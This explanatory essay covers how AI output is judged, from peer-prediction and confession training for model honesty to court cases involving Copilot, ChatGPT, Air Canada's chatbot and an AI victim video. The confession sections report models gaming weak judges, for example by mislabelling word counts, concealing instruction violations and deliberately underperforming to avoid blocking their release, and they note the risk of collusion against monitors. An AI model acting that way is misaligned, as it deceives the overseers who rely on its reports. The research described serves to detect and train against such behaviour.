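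An outside record is usually better corroboration than a second model because its errors have different causes from the first model's. An alarm log may be wrong because its clock was slow or the power failed, but neither fault would make a chatbot more likely to accuse the manager. The log also doesn't change with the wording of the detective's question. Its errors should therefore be nearly uncorrelated with the chatbot's.

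This holds only if the chatbot did not use the record. The alarm log was in the file, so if the detective cites it in support of the chatbot's answer, he is counting the log twice. He needs something the chatbot never saw, such as the manager's bus pass data or a camera recording from the next street. The best corroboration for the payment agent's report of its own work is a record the agent can't alter, such as the bank's statement.

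### Scoring answers without an answer key

Checking assertions one at a time is slow, and developers would rather train models to be honest. Rewards can bias a model's answers, much as a motive can bias a witness's testimony. Rewarding true answers could counter this, but often nobody knows which answers are true.

*Peer prediction*, a method that economists developed for surveys and online reviews, scores an answer by how much it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. A small model called the expert estimates how likely it is that participant B will give a certain answer. It then reads participant A's answer to the same question and estimates again. Participant A's score is

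ln(probability after reading A's answer / probability before)

Suppose the expert first gives B's answer a probability of 20%. If seeing A's answer raises this to 60%, A scores ln 3, or 1.10. If seeing A's answer lowers the probability to 10%, A scores ln 0.5, or −0.69. An honest, detailed answer usually raises the probability, because it gives the expert information about the facts on which B's answer also depends. An empty answer leaves the probability at 20% and scores zero.

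Qiu and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters to give deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. Retraining it with peer prediction scores recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert was about sixty times smaller than the model. Retraining with a much larger model as an ordinary judge worked less well. In a separate test, judges were worse than guessing at detecting deceptive models five to twenty times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

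The mathematical guarantee is narrower than these results may suggest. A participant does best by reporting its own answer honestly if the others do so too, but this does not rule out collusion, which the researchers leave as an open problem. If every participant swapped "yes" and "no", and the expert knew this, the participants' answers would predict one another just as well as before.

Shared errors are a problem even without collusion. If most models share a misconception, an answer that repeats it may predict the others' answers very well. Qiu and colleagues reply in general terms that a better-informed participant can often guess where others will go wrong, so a correct answer may still score highly. That depends on what the answer contains, since the expert could not infer from a bare "Hymenaeus" that the others will say "Hera". Of the testimonial dangers, peer prediction mainly guards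 against insincerity and protects less well against shared mistakes.

### Confessions and immunity

Another approach rewards honesty separately from the main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. Another model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the main answer.

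In one test, the user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" after an 11-word opening sentence, which could fool a judge that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model admitted that the word counts were wrong. As training with this weak judge went on, the main answers fooled it more often, but the confessions became more accurate, even though the same judge scored them. By the end, the model confessed nearly every time it had failed to follow the instructions.

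OpenAI reports that across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model followed its instructions. The model would have concealed about 9% of its violations if it had broken its instructions in half of the cases, and 22% if it had done so in a fifth of them.

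Confession training resembles immunity for witnesses. American prosecutors can compel a witness to testify about her own crimes by guaranteeing that they won't use her words against her, though they can still charge her with perjury if she lies. Confession training similarly removes the penalty for admitting a fault but still penalizes a false account. But it is more generous than most immunity. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare it to a tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained by misbehaving.

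Immunity works because the witness understands and believes the promise, whereas training requires only that honest confessions score better than dishonest ones. Barak and colleagues argue that they usually will, because it is easier to show a judge a real fault than to invent a convincing denial. Even if a denial fools the judge half the time, honest confessions still score better on average if the judge accepts them more than half the time.

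This argument is convincing for faults that are easy to demonstrate, such as a wrong word count, but weaker for subtle ones. If a judge would notice a hidden fault only 2% of the time but would misunderstand an honest explanation of it 10% of the time, denying the fault scores better on average than admitting it. Checking a confession that reports no faults can also be as hard as checking the original answer.

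Some of the failures fit this concern. In a test of whether a model would deliberately answer badly to avoid a score that would prevent its release, confessions got worse after training. Most failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say why. Barak and colleagues also had a monitoring model use confessions to look for influences such as a planted hint. In many cases, this monitor did worse than one that read the model's written reasoning, so an overseer who suspects that an officer's note shaped the answer should not rely on a confession to reveal it.

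Most missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not recognised its mistake. If the payment agent knowingly skipped a supplier, a confession may well reveal it, and the overseer can then check the bank statement for the missing payment. But if the burglary chatbot misread the rota, its confession will probably state that it followed every instruction.

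## Court records: how judges have treated what a model said

The best-known court cases about AI output all differ from the burglary trial, where the detective wants the jury to believe a chatbot. In New York and Texas, expert witnesses used a chatbot's output and presented the result as their own opinion. A Canadian air passenger quoted a chatbot to show that it had misinformed him. In Arizona, software supplied only a face and a voice for words that a woman had written. The cases still show what lawyers were and weren't able to test.

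### An expert's check on his own figures

*In re Weber* (2024), from the Surrogate's Court in Saratoga County, New York, concerned a trust that Susan Weber managed for her nephew Owen, which included a holiday house in the Bahamas. Owen objected that she should have sold the house years earlier and invested the money. His expert, Charles Ranson, assumed that a sale in 2004 would have left $250,000, estimated what that sum would have earned in an index fund, and checked the calculation with Microsoft's Copilot.

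When Ranson testified, he could not remember what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had relied on, or explain how it worked. This left the trustee's lawyers with very little to test. They could have asked Copilot a question themselves, but they had no way of knowing whether it was the one Ranson had asked.

The judge, Jonathan Schopf, tried Copilot anyway, asking it on three of the court's computers what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little over $951,000. Schopf accepted that the differences were small, but thought that any variation cast doubt on Copilot's reliability. In *Lizarraga-Tirado*, by contrast, Kozinski got the same pin when he typed the coordinates into Google Earth.

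The three figures are within about 0.3% of one another, a difference that would hardly matter to an award of damages. Identical figures would not have proved much either, because a model can repeat a mistake. Calculating the amount from the fund's published returns would have been better, and anyone can do that with a spreadsheet. Schopf also noted that Copilot's first figure differed from Ranson's, but that comparison means little without Ranson's prompt.

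Schopf then asked Copilot whether it was reliable. It answered "You bet", but when he asked whether its calculations were good enough for court, it replied that experts should verify them first. The ABA Journal put this exchange in its headline, *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. The exchange deserves less attention than the three calculations, because models' descriptions of their own conduct are unreliable and a more confident answer would not have made the arithmetic any better.

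Ranson insisted that experts in his field generally accept such tools, but he could not name a publication that supported him. General acceptance matters because New York still uses the test that *Daubert* replaced in the federal courts. Schopf contrasted Ranson's evidence with *People v. Wakefield* (2022), in which the state's highest court accepted DNA software after a full hearing on its mathematics and the published research. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should go through the same kind of hearing.

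This ruling did not affect the result. Schopf had already found that Owen had not proved any breach of duty, so there were no damages to calculate. He had also rejected Ranson's figures for reasons unrelated to AI, and confirming the arithmetic with Copilot would not have corrected the figures. The calculation started more than three years too early, because the trust did not own the house until 2008, and it left out the $485,000 that the house sold for in 2022.

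In *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, the law professor Eric Goldman says he thinks a special rule for AI was unnecessary. An expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand over the spreadsheet, and one who asks a chatbot should hand over the questions, because experts already have a duty to explain their methods. That is a good argument against the hearing. A hearing on whether a whole profession accepts Copilot would be expensive, and the court would learn little about one calculation. Schopf also defined AI to include any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence", which could cover much ordinary software.

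The argument is weaker against the duty to disclose. An opponent can demand the prompts only after learning that the expert used a model, and the expert could disclose that in one sentence of the report.

### "0% at fault"

Unlike in *Weber*, lawyers in a 2026 Texas trial had the prompts. The case arose from a January 2020 explosion at the Watson Grinding factory in Houston, which killed three people and injured 18, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026). A worn, badly fitted hose had leaked flammable gas. The plaintiffs alleged that 3M had failed to service the factory's gas detection system properly.

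3M's expert had used ChatGPT to write much of his report. Records that 404 Media obtained for *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* include his request for "an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M's standard of care. He also told ChatGPT that the report should "show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. The prompt is a problem whether or not their estimate is accurate.

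The expert still testified, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could question him about what he had typed, so the question became how much weight to give his report. The prompts mainly impeached him rather than ChatGPT, since the same instruction would have been just as damaging if he had sent it to a junior engineer.

Experiments with leading prompts suggest that an instruction like this would have tended to make ChatGPT argue for 0% whatever the evidence, so its conclusion adds almost nothing to 3M's case. The instruction does not prove that 3M was at fault, since a report written to order may still be correct. But only the maintenance records and other evidence cited in the report could help 3M, and jurors could consider those without the report. The plaintiffs could have demonstrated the instruction's effect by giving ChatGPT the same documents and asking it to show that 3M was 100% at fault.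 If the second report had been as persuasive as the first, the jury would have understood how little ChatGPT's conclusion added, without needing an explanation of language models.

The jury awarded $61.5 million to 24 survivors and found 3M 30% responsible, according to the law firm Arnold & Itkin's announcement, *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026). The verdict does not show what the jury thought of the ChatGPT report or how much one expert's prompts affected 3M's share, because other juries reached very different conclusions about the same explosion. *3M Cleared in Houston Explosion Trial* (Casady, 2026) reports that one jury blamed Watson Grinding alone in May 2026. Another assigned 3M and Watson Grinding 49% each, according to a press release on EZ Newswire.

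### Holding a company to its chatbot's words

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger's claim before the Civil Resolution Tribunal depended on a chatbot's statement being false. Jake Moffatt was booking a flight after a grandmother's death in November 2022. The chatbot on Air Canada's website suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which Air Canada did not allow. *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice*, by the law firm DWW, explains that the chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy.

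The chatbot's words proved that Air Canada had given Moffatt wrong information and that Moffatt had acted on it. Moffatt did not offer them to prove what the policy was, so the tribunal had no reason to ask how often the chatbot was right. Air Canada was also in a much better position than Moffatt to investigate the answer, because it ran the website.

The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and had carelessly given misleading information through the chatbot, and Moffatt had lost money by relying on it. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal thought this amounted to treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", which it called "a remarkable submission", as quoted by the law firm Lerners. Moffatt also did not have to check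 one part of the website against another, as Business Law Today notes. The tribunal awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars, plus interest and fees.

The result is sensible but not a strong precedent. The tribunal handles small claims and is not a court. The law professor Paul Daly (2024) pointed out in an email on *Moffatt v. Air Canada* that an employee represented the airline, and that parties generally appear without lawyers under the tribunal's rules. Air Canada may therefore not have made the best argument available. The conversation took place the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may well have been an older, simpler program.

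Because the claim was for negligence, an airline that had tested its chatbot on thousands of fare questions and corrected the errors it found might have a better defence. It could argue that it had taken reasonable care, even though one customer still got a wrong answer. A court that instead treated the chatbot's message as the company's own promise would not need to consider that argument, and the customer would not need to investigate the company's testing.

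### A dead man's face and his sister's words

In the Arizona case, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey at a traffic light in 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI-made likeness of her brother spoke about forgiveness and addressed Horcasitas.

Judge Todd Lang told the family that he loved the video and thought it was genuine. Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. Lang imposed ten and a half, the longest term available. At the time, the law professor Maura Grossman said in WBHM's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him* that she saw no major legal or ethical problem. The family had shown the video to a judge rather than a jury, and had not submitted it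 as evidence in the usual sense.

On September 30, 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals left the conviction in place but threw out the sentence. Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing, so he had to show a fundamental error, which is harder than showing an ordinary one. The judges found that the video was unreliable because it presented what Wales imagined her brother would say as if he were saying it. They did not object to the video's real footage of Pelkey, as Brown (2026) explains in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*.

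The family had not tried to deceive anyone. The figure introduced itself as an AI recreation. Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that prosecutors argued that the video clearly credited Wales, that she had been close to her brother, and that the script matched something he had written himself. The judges replied that the figure had also called the video "a true representation" of Pelkey, and that "No disclaimer could cure that error."

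The appeal judges concluded that the video had plainly played some role in the sentence, though they could not say exactly how, and that relying on it had made the sentencing unfair. It is unclear even whether the video pushed Lang toward a harsher or a more lenient sentence. Pelkey's family had asked for the maximum and Lang imposed it, although he remarked that he had not heard Pelkey's likeness ask for it. Perhaps the video made Pelkey seem more admirable and his death a greater loss. Wales told reporters that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny found several references to it in the remarks that the appeal judges quoted.

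Wales wrote the script, The Copper Courier reported, so this was not a model's own testimony. The software generated her brother's appearance and voice, but not his words about forgiveness. In hearsay terms, she was the declarant. A court could judge her sincerity and how well she knew her brother without knowing how a language model works. Wales plans to read the same words herself at the new hearing, which would remove the false attribution without changing the message.

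If the family had instead given a model Pelkey's letters and asked it what he would have said, the statement would have been only a continuation to which the model assigned a high probability, not even his sister's belief about him. The Arizona judges' reasoning would apply at least as strongly, and nobody could answer for the content as Wales can.

### A defendant's own prompts

Chatbot records can also be evidence about the person who typed the questions. At a June 2026 trial over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, a federal agent who had helped retrieve the defendant's ChatGPT records described them to the jury. The defendant had repeatedly asked for pictures of a burning city and swore at the chatbot when its response was that the images were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026).

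The prosecution did not need ChatGPT's replies to be accurate. The requests were the defendant's own words, and the replies helped jurors understand what he wrote next. His lawyers could ask the same kinds of questions they would ask about any letter or diary: whether the records were complete, whether someone else had used the account, and whether a request for a picture reveals anything about an intention to start a fire.

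None of these cases decided the harder question of whether a party can use a chatbot's answer to prove what it states, or an agent's log to prove what the agent did.

### Who has to disclose the prompts

Ontario's draft civil rules address the problem that arose in *Weber* and the Watson Grinding trial. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the committee that wrote them, described them to Wilbur. If a party acknowledges that AI produced some of its evidence, the court may require it to identify the system, the training data, and the inputs and prompts, and to show that the output is valid and reliable. If a court finds that a party used AI-generated material without disclosing it, the court will presume the material inadmissible.

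The draft lets the judge decide whether the other side can see the prompts, because they may reveal a lawyer's strategy and may be privileged. Lauwers explained that a party may keep its prompts secret, but the court may then refuse to admit the evidence. He gave the example of a dispute about an employee's work, where asking a model to compare the employee's productivity with that of colleagues will give a different result from asking it to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity.

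This is a fair compromise. A party that wants the court to rely on an answer can't reasonably hide the question, and one that only wants help with its strategy can keep the conversation private by not using it as evidence. But a judge who orders disclosure should ask for every prompt on the same subject. If 3M's expert had first asked neutrally how far 3M was to blame, received an answer of 40% and then asked for a report showing 0%, the first answer would have been more useful. If a party had to disclose only its final prompt, it could easily write a neutral one once it knew what answer it wanted.

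Training data will be harder to obtain, because the party using a chatbot has no access to it. The presumption against undisclosed AI material helps only if somebody discovers that AI was used. It may mainly affect honest lawyers, by giving them a good reason to ask their experts about AI before filing a report.

Lauwers's committee had submitted an amended draft to the province's attorney general by early November 2026, and he expected revised text that month. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's 2024 guidelines, which instead cover judges' own use of AI, judges must not hand their decisions over to it. Schopf did not do this when he questioned Copilot, because he was testing the tool rather than asking it for a ruling.

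Since August 2025, Louisiana has required lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. This helps against forged recordings but not against a chatbot's wrong answer. Draft Rule 707 would address such errors but is not in force. Other judges in New York may find Schopf's ruling persuasive but do not have to follow it.

### Why the reported cases are a poor sample

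Judges usually issue a written ruling on AI evidence only if someone notices the AI, objects to it and pursues the objection until the judge gives reasons. Many disputes end before that. If the parties in *Weber* had settled before the hearing, there would be no decision about Copilot. If Ranson had not mentioned Copilot, the judge would still have rejected his figures, but the decision would not have discussed AI. Juries give no reasons, so the Watson Grinding verdicts reveal little.

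The law firm Rivkin Radler observes in *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* that courts have paid less attention to generative AI when its use has no obvious defect, and it treats *Weber* as an exception. Lauwers told Wilbur that the most common problems on appeal in Ontario are invented citations and quotations that AI has altered. Anyone can look up a citation and find that the case doesn't exist, but a plausible mistake in an expert's calculation may never be discovered.

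The resulting sample can badly distort estimates of how often the evidence is wrong. Suppose experts use a model in 1,000 reports, and 50 of those reports contain a serious error as a result. If opponents expose half of the bad reports and also challenge 1% of the good ones, judges would see 25 bad reports and about 10 good ones. About 71% of the disputed reports would be bad, compared with 5% of all reports. Someone who counted only rulings would overestimate the error rate and miss the other 25 bad reports.

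Court records can still show which questions exposed a problem, such as asking Ranson for his prompt. But they don't provide enough information to calculate a likelihood ratio for a chatbot's accusation, because courts rarely learn what happened in cases where nobody objected.

AI use may be least visible in small claims cases. Kathryn Manning, a lawyer on the Ontario committee, told Wilbur that a small claims judge was seeing more and more AI-generated material. Some of it was better written than what people used to file, but the judge worried about its accuracy. People in these cases often have no lawyer to ask how the other side produced a document, and the sums are usually too small to justify an expert or an appeal.
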